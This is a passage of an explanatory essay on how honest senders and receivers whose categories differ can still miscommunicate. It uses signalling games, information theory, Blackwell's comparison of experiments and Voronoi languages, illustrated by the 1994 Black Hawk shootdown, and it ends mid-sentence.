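# Truthful communication between agents that categorise the world differently

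## Senders, receivers and the ways their categories can differ

When two agents categorise the world differently, both can be honest and the listener can still end up believing something false. A doctor's "severe" may start at a different point from the patient's, and an AI model may distinguish things that its user treats as the same. Philosophers of language, organisational economists and game theorists all study this problem. Game theorists use sender-receiver games, in which one agent, the sender, has information and sends a message, and another, the receiver, reads it and acts.

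### The helicopters over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, a multinational mission that protected Kurdish refugees and kept Iraqi aircraft out of the airspace north of the 36th parallel. The fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew.

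*Language and the Theory of the Firm* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2006) uses the Black Hawk accident to show the harm incompatible vocabularies can do. Drawing on Scott Snook's 2000 book about the accident, the paper reports that the Air Force understood "aircraft" to include helicopters, while Army pilots understood it to exclude them. A standing order required fighters to sweep the zone before any allied aircraft entered. Suppose an Army officer had said that no Army aircraft were in the zone yet. By Army usage that would have been true even with two Black Hawks already there, but an Air Force pilot who believed it would have had reason to think that any helicopter on the radar was hostile. The crew of the AWACS, the radar plane that controlled the airspace, likewise thought it was responsible for aeroplanes but not helicopters.

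Snook found other such differences. The Army used "AOR" (area of responsibility) to mean the area outside northern Iraq, while the Air Force used it to mean northern Iraq itself. The services also differed over the rules for IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a system in which one aircraft sends an electronic query and the other's transponder answers with a code. Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* gives the codes for that day as 42 outside the zone and 52 inside it. The Black Hawk pilots did not know there were two codes and stayed on 42.

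One misunderstanding happened inside the Air Force, between two men flying side by side. The lead pilot called out two Iraqi helicopters and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two". The lead pilot took this as confirmation; the wingman later testified that it meant only that he saw two helicopters. (He gave that testimony while facing possible charges, which is a reason for some caution about it.)

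The words mattered less than Crémer and colleagues suggest, at least for the transponders. They write that the IFF confusion led to the helicopters being identified as enemies. But according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, the settings that the pilots described for several of their queries should have displayed a reply whatever the code. The evidence on the word "aircraft" is more mixed. The president of the Air Force's accident board, whose opinion GAO reprints, recorded a "general misunderstanding" about how far the Airspace Control Order applied to the helicopters. That fits Snook's account but does not single out the word as the cause. Leveson and colleagues offer another reason why the Army crews saw no breach: the crews were officially exempt from the rule about the sweep, and nobody had told the fighter pilots. One official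 familiar with the investigations counted over 130 separate mistakes. The case is therefore a good example of how honest speakers can mislead each other, but a poor guide to how often that alone causes harm.

### A game with two lanterns

The philosopher David Lewis gave the problem its simplest formal version in *Convention* (1969), where he asked how signals could acquire meanings if people had no earlier language in which to agree on them. In one of his examples, a sexton hangs lanterns in a church tower to tell Paul Revere which way the British are coming.

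A *state* is one complete way the relevant part of the world could be. This reduced version of the game has two equally likely states, an attack by land and an attack by sea. The sexton sees which it is and hangs one lantern or two. Revere sees only the lanterns and sends the defenders to the road or to the shore. Both get 1 if the defenders go to the right place and 0 otherwise, so this is a game of *common interest*, meaning that sender and receiver get the same payoff from every action in every state. A *strategy* is a full plan that gives a message for each state (for the sender) or an action for each message (for the receiver). Each side has four strategies, and the table gives the average payoff for all sixteen combinations.

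| Sexton's plan | One: road; two: shore | One: shore; two: road | Always road | Always shore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land: one; sea: two | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Land: two; sea: one | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always one | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always two | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Six of the sixteen pairs qualify. Two of them have a payoff of 1, and in both, Revere learns from the lanterns what the sexton saw. Which number of lanterns stands for land is a convention. These equilibria are *informative*, meaning that the receiver's action depends on the message. The other four are in the bottom right corner of the table, where the sexton hangs the same lanterns whatever he sees and Revere ignores them. These are *babbling equilibria*, which Sobel (2007) defines in *Signaling Games* as equilibria in which the message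 does not depend on the state and the action does not depend on the message. Babbling is an equilibrium even though both men would prefer to communicate, because neither can start doing so alone.

Lanterns are *cheap talk*, meaning messages that bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs. In *Lecture 3*, lecture notes on signalling games, Wolitzky (2024) distinguishes cheap talk from signals that themselves affect payoffs, such as a worker going to college to impress employers. Cheap talk affects outcomes only through how the sender and receiver use it, so a difference in usage can do a lot of harm.

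The zeros in the table occur when the sexton follows one convention and Revere follows the other. Each man's strategy is sensible and is half of a perfect equilibrium, but together they send the defenders to the wrong place every time. Honest signalling then does worse than babbling, which sends them to the right place half the time.

Those cells are not equilibria, and the reason matters. In Sobel's formulation the receiver's beliefs have to match the sender's actual practice. If the prior probability of state *t* is π(*t*), and the sender sends message *s* in that state with probability μ(*t*, *s*), then on receiving *s* the receiver must believe in *t* with probability

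μ(*t*, *s*)π(*t*) / Σ μ(*t*′, *s*)π(*t*′),

where the sum runs over all states *t*′. This is Bayes' rule, and it leaves no room for misreading: a receiver in equilibrium knows how the sender uses "aircraft". To represent what happened over Iraq, a theorist has to add something to the standard game. Either the agents are uncertain about each other's usage, or something limits what they can see, say or tell apart.

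### Partitions, and why they come to differ

An agent's categories are usually described by a *partition*, which divides the states into groups that do not overlap and together cover every state. Each group is a *cell*, and the agent treats the states within a cell as the same. In a world of six equally likely states, numbered 1 to 6, an agent who can tell only low from high has the partition {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}. An agent who can also tell state 1 from the other low states has the partition {1}, {2,3}, {4,5,6}. The second partition is a *refinement* of the first because it splits one of the first's cells and never groups states that the first separates.

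Crémer and colleagues define a technical vocabulary, or code, as such a partition. In their model, a salesman describes each client's problem to an engineer using one word from a limited set. The engineer must work out which of the problems covered by that word the client has, which takes more work when the word is broader. They prove that the best code gives narrow words to frequent problems and broad words to rare ones.

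Different surroundings should therefore produce different partitions, even among equally competent people. In the three-problem example, the agents can learn two words and problem 3 is the most common. If problem 3 comes up 60 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent each, and the engineer's work equals the number of problems the word leaves open, the best code is {3}, {1,2}. The engineer's average work is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. A firm whose clients mostly bring problem 1 would choose {1}, {2,3} for the same reason. If the original firm used that code, its engineer's average work would rise to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8.

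Something like this seems to have happened at the Broad Institute, a genomics centre in Massachusetts. Crémer and colleagues learned from one of its directors that people communicated well within groups organised by function, but scientists and engineers from different areas could not understand each other. In 2002 and 2003 the institute built a common vocabulary from the terms of statistical process control.

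The model also predicts that two organisations choosing their codes to minimise cost will either share one language or keep entirely separate ones; a partly shared "dialect" is never best. This result fits the helicopter case less well, because the Army and the Air Force look much more like speakers of two dialects, with most words in common and a few that differ. Dialects are arguably more dangerous than separate languages, since people who share no vocabulary at least know that they need an interpreter.

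### Four kinds of mismatch

Two partitions of the six states can fail to match in several ways, and so can the labels on them.

| Mismatch | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Finer | {1,2} {3,4} {5,6} | {1,2,3,4} {5,6} |
| Shifted | {1,2,3} {4,5,6} | {1,2} {3,4,5,6} |
| Crossing | {1,2,3} {4,5,6} | {1,4} {2,5} {3,6} |
| Relabelled | "red" {1,2,3}, "blue" {4,5,6} | "blue" {1,2,3}, "red" {4,5,6} |

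When one agent's categories subdivide the other's, neither has to say anything false. If the finer agent sends "3 or 4", the coarser one records "1 to 4", which is true but vaguer. If the coarser agent sends "1 to 4", the finer one cannot tell which of its two cells applies, but it is not misled. Errors arise when the finer agent does not realise how coarse the other's categories are. The Black Hawk crews had one transponder code where the Air Force had two, so a fighter pilot could take the absence of code 52 as a sign of an unknown aircraft, although the crews had never chosen between the codes.

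With shifted boundaries, the two sides agree almost everywhere. In the table they differ only on state 3, which the sender calls "low" and the receiver would call "high". The *sender's meaning* of a word is the set of states it covers by the sender's boundaries, and the *receiver's meaning* is the set it covers by the receiver's. For "low", the sender's meaning is {1,2,3} and the receiver's meaning is {1,2}. If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and "high" begins at 0.5 for one agent and at 0.6 for the other, they disagree a tenth of the time. Such a difference is easy to miss, because two people can compare many cases without finding one they disagree on. The services' meanings of "aircraft" differed in this way, though they agreed about every jet.

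Crossing partitions are worse. For example, six states can be arranged in two rows, 1 2 3 above 4 5 6, with the sender sorting by row and the receiver by column. The receiver gives each column a probability of one third both before and after hearing "top row". The report is precise and correct, but the receiver learns nothing about which of its own categories applies. In a milder case, a receiver who sorts by odd and even learns a little from "top row", since two of the three states in that row are odd.

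Relabelling leaves the boundaries where they are and swaps the names. "AOR" comes close to a pure case. While it lasts, the damage is total, as in the zeros of the lantern game: the receiver is wrong in every state. It is also the cheapest mismatch to repair, because once either side learns about the swap, nothing further stands in the way. No such discovery would help the agents who sort by row and by column. One of them would have to draw new distinctions. (How people in experiments repair clashing codes is a separate matter from whether a repair exists.)

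### Where the mismatch sits

The effects of a mismatch depend on where it occurs as well as on its shape. A mismatch of the same shape can occur in what the sender can observe, in which words exist, in how the receiver interprets them, or in which distinctions affect the receiver's payoff.

In the shifted example, the receiver chooses between two actions. One is right in states 1 and 2, and the other is right in states 3 to 6. Both agents get 1 if the receiver chooses the right action and 0 otherwise. The sender's boundary still falls between 3 and 4.

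Suppose the sender draws the boundary where she does because her instrument cannot distinguish state 3 from states 1 and 2. The receiver knows this. When he hears "low", he gives the first action a two-thirds chance of being right, so he takes it and fails in state 3. He succeeds in five of the six states, and a better vocabulary would not increase that number.

Now suppose the sender sees all six states but has only two words. If she can use them as she likes, she can say "low" only in states 1 and 2, and the receiver will always be right, because two words are enough to choose between two actions. If custom or regulation ties "low" to states 1, 2 and 3, the receiver is again right only five times in six until somebody adds a word or changes the rule.

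Next, put the mismatch in the reading. The sender sees everything and uses "low" for {1,2,3}, while the receiver takes it to mean {1,2}. He again succeeds in five states out of six, but this time he is certain when he should not be. To see what that costs, give him a third option, "check again", which pays 0.8 in every state. A receiver who knows the sender's boundary will check whenever he hears "low", because 0.8 beats two thirds, and his average payoff rises to 0.9. The misreader sees no reason to check and stays at about 0.83. The F-15 pilots had such an option. Officials told GAO that the mission's rules were meant to slow an engagement down, and the wingman said in hindsight that the pilots should have made another pass, but that at the time he was "comfortable with the decision". (Reading can also fail more crudely, when a receiver cannot tell two messages apart at all.)

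The final variation changes only the payoffs, so that either action is right in state 3. The two agents still disagree about what "low" means, but the disagreement does not lower their payoffs.

The same disagreement about state 3 can therefore be impossible to repair, easy to repair, hidden by false confidence, or harmless. A theorem about senders who have too few words need not hold for receivers who misread them, so anyone applying a result from this field has to check where the disagreement is assumed to arise.

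The "aircraft" confusion was a difference in how the two services read the word. Army and Air Force pilots could all tell a helicopter from a jet, and both services had the word "helicopter", so in principle one sentence in a briefing would have fixed it.

Once we know how the agents' categories differ and where the difference lies, three questions remain. The first is which informative equilibria exist, and whether the agents can reach one instead of babbling or misunderstanding each other. The second is how much is lost in communication, which depends on whether we measure lost information or bad decisions. The third is what happens when the sender has aims of her own and can profit from the difference between what a message means to her and what it means to the receiver. This makes the first two questions harder to answer.

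Whether a statement counts as truthful may depend on what the sender knows about the receiver's categories. When the sender says "low" in state 3, her statement is true by her own definition of the word but false by the receiver's. If she knows nothing about the receiver's boundary, few people would call her a liar. If she knows exactly where it lies and says "low" anyway, her statement is still true by her definition, but it is much less clear that she has been honest.

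## How much information survives translation between two sets of categories

Suppose an honest sender reports which of her categories the state of the world falls into, and the receiver wants to know which of his categories it falls into. Assume for now that he knows where her boundaries lie, so he does not misread the report. We can measure what he gains from it in bits of information or by how much it improves his decisions, and the two measures can rank the same messages in opposite orders.

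### Counting in bits

*Entropy* measures the uncertainty of someone who knows only how probable each possibility is. If the possibilities have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Six equally likely states have an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A receiver who only wants to know whether the state is low ({1,2,3}) or high ({4,5,6}) starts with 1 bit of uncertainty.

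*Mutual information* is the amount by which a message reduces that uncertainty on average. If *R* is the receiver's category and *M* the message, then

*I*(*M*; *R*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* | *M*),

where *H*(*R* | *M*) is the entropy that remains after the message, averaged over the messages he might get. That remainder is the loss, meaning what the receiver still does not know about his own categories.

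Both measures come from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Crémer and colleagues point out that information theorists generally assume that the sender must transmit everything, and they look for the shortest code that will do so. Here the categories are fixed, and we want to know how much information gets through.

Suppose three senders report to the low/high receiver. The first uses the cells {1}, {2,3}, {4,5,6}. Each of her messages tells him whether the state is low or high, so he gains the full bit. The second uses {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}. Her reports of {1,2} and {5,6} also tell him which it is, but {3,4} leaves low and high equally likely. She reports {3,4} a third of the time, so the loss is 1/3 bit and the mutual information is 2/3 bit. The third uses {1,4}, {2,5}, {3,6}. Each of these cells has one low state and one high state, so he learns nothing about whether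 the state is low or high.

| Sender's cells | Entropy of her message | Mutual information | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} {2,3} {4,5,6} | 1.46 | 1 | 0 |
| {1,2} {3,4} {5,6} | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| {1,4} {2,5} {3,6} | 1.58 | 0 | 1 |

The pairs and the columns are equally detailed, since each has three cells of two states. They differ only in how their boundaries line up with the receiver's.

Although mutual information is symmetric, the loss depends on who is reporting to whom. Suppose the sender who knows only low and high reports to a receiver who thinks in pairs. When the receiver hears "low", he gives {1,2} a probability of 2/3 and {3,4} a probability of 1/3. He gains 2/3 bit, just as the low/high receiver did when the pairs sender reported to him. But he started with log₂ 3 bits of uncertainty rather than 1, so his loss is log₂ 3 − 2/3, or about 0.92 bits. He learns only about 42 per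 cent of what he wanted to know, while the low/high receiver learned two-thirds.

A small difference in where two agents draw a boundary can lose a surprisingly large share of the information. If the sender calls states 1 to 3 "low" and 4 to 6 "high", and the receiver's categories are {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}, they disagree only about state 3. The receiver starts with 0.92 bits of uncertainty about which of his categories applies. "High" removes all of it, but "low" removes none, because it only changes the odds from two to one in favour of {3,4,5,6} to two to one in favour of {1,2}. On average, half the information is lost. On the scale from 0 to 1, if "high" starts at 0.5 for the sender and 0.6 for the receiver, the receiver gets 0.61 of the 0.97 bits he needs.

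These figures are ceilings. For the agents who had merely swapped "red" and "blue", the mutual information is a full bit, but the receiver gets it only once he knows about the swap. (A sender with only a few words for a continuous scale loses information too, but how much depends on which words the two sides settle on, and that is a question about equilibria.)

### The best true statement in foreign categories

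A figure in bits is an average and does not help the sender decide what to say. Suppose the receiver asks "Is it low?" and the sender sees only pairs. If she sees {1,2} she can answer yes, and if she sees {5,6} she can answer no. If she sees {3,4}, the truthful answer is that she cannot tell.

Rough set theory, introduced by the computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak, has names for the parts of this answer. The *lower approximation* of a concept is the union of the speaker's cells that lie wholly inside it. For "low" that is {1,2}, the states in which she can be sure that "low" applies. The *upper approximation* is the union of the cells that overlap the concept, here {1,2,3,4}, the states in which she cannot rule "low" out. The *boundary region* is the difference between them, {3,4}. She can give a definite answer in the other four of the six states, and each definite answer conveys the whole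 bit, which gives the average of 2/3 bit.

A sender also needs the upper approximation if she has to volunteer what she knows in the receiver's words. Her strongest true statement names every one of his cells that overlaps her own. If she knows {1,2}, she says "low", but if she knows {3,4}, she can only say "low or high", which is true but uninformative.

With the roles reversed, someone who thinks in pairs might ask the low/high agent whether the state is in {1,2}. The lower approximation of this set is empty and the upper one is {1,2,3}, so the low/high agent can sometimes answer no but never yes. If she were asked about {3,4}, she could answer neither yes nor no.

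Approximations keep only what is certain. A sender who knows only that the number is low can neither confirm nor rule out that it is odd, so an approximation tells a receiver who sorts numbers into odd and even nothing. If the receiver can use probabilities, he learns about 0.08 bits from "low".

*Approximative Query Techniques for Agents with Heterogeneous Ontologies and Perceptive Capabilities* (Doherty, Szałas and Łukaszewicz, 2004) applies the idea to agents whose vocabularies only partly overlap. In its example, a ground operator questions a drone flying over a road. The operator wants all pairs of connected brown objects, but the drone has no word for "connected". It can report what colour objects are and whether two objects have a visible connection, are close together, or move at the same speed. The operator knows two rules that link the vocabularies: objects with a visible connection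 are connected, and connected objects are always close together and move at the same speed.

From these rules, the operator's software builds two questions in words the drone has. The first uses the *weakest sufficient condition*, the least demanding description that guarantees the original one. In this case, it is a visible connection between two brown objects. The second uses the *strongest necessary condition*, the most demanding description that every true case must meet. Here, it is two brown objects close together at the same speed. The example has five objects on the road. Objects 1 and 2 meet the sufficient condition, so they are certainly a connected brown pair. Objects 2 and 3 meet only the necessary condition, so they may be one. The operator can exclude every other pair.

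No more informative question is possible with the shared words and linking rules. Finding the two conditions can be computationally hard, although Doherty and colleagues identify a large class of formulas for which it takes only polynomial time. The bigger weakness is that the certainty depends entirely on the linking rules. If some visibly connected objects were not actually connected, the operator would be confidently wrong and could not tell from the drone's answer.

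Agents can also share every word but differ in what they can see. *Communication between agents with heterogeneous perceptual capabilities* (Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas, 2007) gives the example of a drone that cannot tell dark red from brown and an operator who cannot tell dark red from red. The operator asks which colours occur among a group of objects on the road. The drone answers that red certainly does, and that red, brown and dark red all may. Because the operator cannot tell red from dark red, and dark red is not certain, she cannot be certain of red either. She is left with three possible colours and no certain ones, although each agent confuses only one pair of colours.

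That final step is open to doubt. The operator cannot tell red from dark red by sight, but she can tell the words apart. If she knows that the drone can see the difference, she learns from its answer "red" that the object is red rather than dark red, which she could not have seen herself. Doherty and colleagues' rule fits better when she must then find the red object by sight.

### A dangerous state

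Measuring information in bits treats all distinctions alike, but a receiver who has to act may care about only one of them. Suppose the receiver knows that state 3 is dangerous. He can check, which averts the danger but lowers his payoff by 1. If he does not check and the state is 3, his payoff falls by 10.

Without any message, the danger has a probability of 1/6. The receiver's expected loss is 10/6 if he doesn't check and 1 if he does, so he always checks. If the sender has one word for {1,2,3} and another for {4,5,6}, the receiver needs to check only when he hears the word for the low states, which raises the probability of danger to 1/3. His expected loss falls to 1/2.

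Suppose instead that the sender has one word for state 3 and another for all the other states. The receiver then checks only when the state is 3, and his expected cost is 1/6. Messages in this vocabulary carry less information on average than those in the previous one, about 0.65 bits instead of 1, because five times out of six the receiver hears the word he expected, the one for the other states.

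| Sender's cells | Bits about the state | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 | 1 |
| {1,2,3} {4,5,6} | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1,2} {3,4} {5,6} | 1.58 | 1/3 |
| {1,4} {2,5} {3,6} | 1.58 | 1/3 |
| {3} {1,2,4,5,6} | 0.65 | 1/6 |

Even a complete description of the state could not bring the loss below 1/6, so the remaining 1.93 bits don't help with this decision. Learning the column gave the receiver no information about low and high, yet here it helps him more than a perfect report of low and high would.

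The value of a message depends on the stakes as well as the category boundaries. If an unchecked danger caused a loss of only 2, the receiver would not check without a message. He would not check after hearing "low" either, because his expected loss from not checking would be 2/3, which is less than the loss of 1 from checking. The one-bit message would then be worth nothing to him, because it could not change what he does. The word for state 3 alone would still halve his expected loss, from 1/3 to 1/6.

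The rule that Crémer and colleagues derived, narrow words for frequent problems, assumes that only the breadth of a word affects its cost. Once some mistakes cost more than others, a state can deserve its own word without being common. (A receiver who has no concept of the danger raises a different problem, about truthfulness as much as information.)

### Ranking messages for every decision

A sender often does not know what the receiver will use her message for, so she might want to know when one source of information is at least as good as another for any decision the receiver might face.

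Statisticians took up this question around 1950, calling a source of information an "experiment". In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) adopted a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it allows every pattern of expected losses that the other allows. He connected this with a condition that does not involve decisions, but he could prove the two equivalent only for problems with two states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credited Sherman and Stein with the proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes and gave a new proof without that restriction.

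The condition is that the worse source be a *garbling* of the better one. Suppose source A produces message *a* in state *s* with probability P(*a* | *s*), and likewise for source B. Then B is a garbling of A if there are fixed probabilities λ(*b* | *a*) such that

P(*b* | *s*) = Σ λ(*b* | *a*) P(*a* | *s*),

where the sum runs over A's messages. In other words, someone who has A's message and no other knowledge of the state could imitate B by replacing each message with another, perhaps at random. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, explain why one half of Blackwell's theorem is easy. Anyone who has A can garble its messages himself and then act as he would have acted on B, so he never has a reason to prefer B. The hard half is the converse, that if B is not a garbling of A, some decision exists for which B is better.

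Merging cells of a partition of the states is a garbling, so a refinement is at least as good as the coarser partition for every decision. When neither partition refines the other, which one is better can depend on the decision. Suppose there are six equally likely states. One sender reports which pair the state is in, {1,2}, {3,4} or {5,6}, and another reports whether it is low, {1,2,3}, or high, {4,5,6}. The receiver has two actions, one right below some threshold and the other right above it. If the threshold lies between 3 and 4, he is always right with the low/high report, but with the pairs he has to guess in {3,4} and is right five times in six. If it lies between 2 and 3, he is always right with the pairs, but with the low/high report he is unsure after "low" and is right at best five times in six.

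In general, if one partition does not refine another, at least one cell of the first contains two states that the second separates. Someone betting on which of those two states is true does better with the second partition, provided both states can occur. When each partition separates states that the other lumps together, each is better for some bet. A sender choosing between two such vocabularies therefore has to consider what the receiver wants to do.

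Adding distinctions does not always add value. Green and Stokey (1978), in *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons*, note that one source can be more informative than another without refining it, because the worse source may divide up things that have no bearing on the state. A sender who reports low or high together with the day of the week has more categories than one who reports both the pairs and the columns, but knows less about the state. Green and Stokey also prove that whenever Blackwell's order ranks two sources, both can be described as partitions of some larger set, with the better one refining the worse. Partitions are therefore more general than they look, because random noise can be treated as one more feature of the world that some categories record.

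Economists have tried to rank more information sources by comparing them on fewer kinds of decision. *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2022) studies a class that includes problems where higher states call for higher actions. *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) offers rankings suited to choices between two actions. These restrictions can help with noisy sources, but they do little for agents whose category boundaries fall in different places, because the threshold decisions that separated the pairs from low and high already had only two actions, with the higher action right in the higher states.

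Mutual information ranks every pair of sources, and it never reverses a ranking given by Blackwell's order. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states that one source is better than another for every decision exactly when it reduces expected uncertainty at least as much by every concave measure of uncertainty. Entropy is one such measure, and the receiver's expected loss in the danger example is another. If he gives the danger a probability of *q*, that loss is the smaller of 1 and 10*q*. The low/high report reduces entropy more, while the word for state 3 reduces expected loss more, so neither message can be better for every decision.

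Which measure to use depends on the purpose. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a measure based on Shannon's for experiments that aim to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. This measure can be a poor guide for a sender whose receiver is about to act.

Rauh and colleagues give an example in which a sender with coarser categories is more useful than one with finer categories. The states are A, B and C, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, and there are two signals, 0 and 1. The receiver earns 1 for recognising B or C, but its choice does not matter in A. Both senders always send 1 in C. The finer sender always sends 0 in A, and in B she sends 1 with probability 2/3. The coarser sender cannot tell A from B, and in both she sends 0 with probability 2/3.

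The finer sender's signals carry about 0.66 bits about the state and the coarser sender's about 0.31, yet the receiver earns 3/8 on average with the finer sender and 1/2 with the coarser one. Most of what the finer sender conveys is about A, where it does not matter, and she usually gives the same signal for B and C, the two states he needs to distinguish. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem because the coarsening happens before the sender picks a signal, so the receiver could not reproduce it by garbling the finer sender's messages. The finer sender could do better by using her two signals differently, but she cannot know that without knowing the decision.

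Blackwell's order also gives a strict definition of what two sets of categories have in common. *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026), building on work by Kolchinsky, uses a quantity called redundancy, which is the most information one can have about the state without outperforming any single source on any decision. For two partitions, we can find it by merging overlapping cells until none overlap. The cells {1}, {2,3}, {4,5,6} and the cells {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} merge into low and high, so their redundancy is 1 bit. The pairs {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} merge with low and high into a single cell containing everything, because {3,4} overlaps both. Their redundancy is therefore zero, although their mutual information is 2/3 bit.

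When the redundancy is zero, the only statement both agents can express exactly is one that is true in every state. The colours in the drone example merge in the same way. The operator groups dark red with red, and the drone groups it with brown, so no colour remained certain after the answer had passed through both sets of categories.

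## Equilibria when both sides want the same outcome

When the sender and receiver always receive the same payoff, their best joint strategy is always an equilibrium. There are also worse equilibria, and they may settle on one of those instead.

### Why the best plan is an equilibrium

When the sender and receiver have the same payoffs, a pair of strategies with the highest average payoff is an equilibrium. If either agent could gain by changing strategy alone, the other would gain the same amount, and the new pair would have a payoff above the highest one, which is impossible. A finite game always has a best pair because it has only finitely many pairs. Bauch (2024), in *Effects of noise on the grammar of languages*, proves that one also exists when the states form a continuum and noise garbles some of the messages.

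Babbling is an equilibrium too, as in the lantern game, because neither side can start communicating alone.

Neither side needs to randomise. A random plan's payoff is an average of the payoffs of non-random plans, so at least one of those plans does at least as well. Without randomness, the sender's cell determines her message, and the message as the receiver perceives it determines his action. The number of distinct actions he takes therefore cannot exceed the number of her cells, the number of words, or the number of messages he can tell apart.

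Suppose the sender sees only which pair the state is in, {1,2}, {3,4} or {5,6}, and has two words, "low" and "high". The receiver guesses whether the state is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, and both get 1 if he is right. In the best plan she says "low" for {1,2} and "high" for {5,6}. For {3,4} she may use either word, since his guess will be right half the time whichever she picks. His accuracy is

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/6.

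When she sees {3,4}, she cannot be certain that either word is true. If their convention is to say "low" in that case, she says "low" in states 1 to 4, and a receiver who knows this assigns a probability of 3/4 to the state being low when he hears the word.

A third word, "middle", would raise the mutual information from 0.46 to 0.67 bits but leave his accuracy at 5/6, because he would still have to guess. The word becomes useful once he has a third action, checking, which gives a payoff of 0.8 in every state. With two words, the best average payoff is about 0.87, which he gets by checking when he hears "low" and guessing when he hears "high". With three words, he checks only when he hears "middle", and the average rises to about 0.93.

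The game with two words and two actions has 32 pairs of strategies, of which 12 are equilibria. Four of these reach 5/6 and the other eight only 1/2. In four of those eight, the sender uses one word for {3,4} and the other for both outer pairs, so she isn't babbling and the receiver learns something about the state. But low and high remain equally likely after either word, and he makes the same guess every time. Bauch gives a similar example on a continuous scale, with one word for the centre and another for both ends.

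Communication can beat silence if learning that the sender is in a particular one of her cells would change the receiver's best action. She can then use one word for that cell and another for all the others. This plan beats silence, so the best plan does too, and the best plan is an equilibrium. If she sees only the columns {1,4}, {2,5} and {3,6}, no cell makes low or high more likely, and no plan does better than 1/2.

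### Many states and few words

There are far more colours and temperatures than words for them. Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel study this case in *Voronoi Languages* (2009). The sender sees a point in a space of one or more dimensions and sends one of a few words. The receiver then picks a point, and both lose more the further it is from the one the sender saw.

If the sender knows which point the receiver picks for each word, her best word is the one whose point is nearest to what she saw. This rule divides the space into *Voronoi cells*, each containing everything closer to one of the receiver's points than to any other. The cells are convex, so anything between two members of a category also belongs to it. The receiver should answer each word with the point that minimises the expected loss over that word's cell, which is the cell's average if the loss is squared error.

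A *Voronoi language* meets both conditions. Jäger and colleagues prove that the Voronoi languages that use every word are exactly the strict equilibria. In a strict equilibrium, anyone who changes strategy alone does worse, except for changes that don't matter, such as using a different word for a point on a boundary.

On a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely and squared error as the loss, the conditions leave only one way to use *n* words, up to swapping the labels. Let the boundaries be *b*₀ = 0, *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ = 1, and let *a*ⱼ be the receiver's answer to word *j*. His answer is the midpoint of the cell, and each boundary lies halfway between two neighbouring answers:

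*a*ⱼ = (*b*ⱼ₋₁ + *b*ⱼ)/2 and *b*ⱼ = (*a*ⱼ + *a*ⱼ₊₁)/2.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *b*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ₋₁ = *b*ⱼ₊₁ − *b*ⱼ. Neighbouring cells are therefore equally wide, and each has width 1/*n*. The average squared distance from the midpoint of an interval of width *w* is *w*²/12, so the expected loss is

1/(12*n*²).

A vocabulary of one word conveys no information, and the loss is 1/12. Adding a second word reduces the loss to 1/48, with the boundary between them at 1/2 and the answers at 1/4 and 3/4. Each further doubling of the vocabulary divides the loss by four.

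This assumes that the sender can put her boundaries where she likes. If she has two words and sees only which third of the scale the value is in, one word must cover two thirds of the scale. The loss is then 1/36, a third more than if she could place the boundary freely. Mishearing increases the loss more. In Bauch's noisy version of the two-word game, the receiver moves his answers towards the middle to allow for errors. If one word in ten reaches him as the other word, his best answers are 0.3 and 0.7, and the loss roughly doubles.

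Extra words reduce the loss less when the states vary in two respects than when they vary in one. Jäger and colleagues find that, with many words and evenly spread states, hexagonal cells do better than squares or triangles. Their loss is about 0.16/*n*, where *n* is the number of words, so doubling the vocabulary only halves it.

In two dimensions, agents can also get stuck with the worse of two languages. On a square with two words there are two Voronoi languages: one splits the square down the middle, with a loss of 5/48 (about 0.104), and the other splits it along a diagonal, with a loss of 1/9 (about 0.111). No agent gains by abandoning the diagonal language on its own. But if more successful strategies spread through a population, a small group can undermine the diagonal language by tilting the boundary and adjusting its interpretations to match.

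When a language has two words to divide up a rectangle that is not quite square, the worse division can be stable. Suppose the sides are 1.2 and 1. Splitting the long side gives an average loss of about 0.113, and splitting the short side gives about 0.141, but any small change to either division makes communication worse. Similarly, if temperature varied a little more than humidity, a community whose only two weather words meant "humid" and "dry" would be stuck with them unless enough people switched to "hot" and "cold" together. The worse division stops being stable once the long side is more than about 1.22 times the short one.

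Random changes in strategy may eventually free a population from an inefficient language. *Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (2013) studies agents who imitate one another and occasionally change strategy at random, and finds that in the long run they mostly coordinate on a single efficient language. An inefficient language could still last for a very long time, because the result only describes the long run.

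### Codes, dialects and translators

When some states are more common than others, the simulations by Jäger and colleagues produce small categories for the common ones and large categories for the rare ones. Crémer and colleagues reach the same rule with a different cost, the engineer's work in finding out which problem the client has. The expected *diagnosis cost* of a code is

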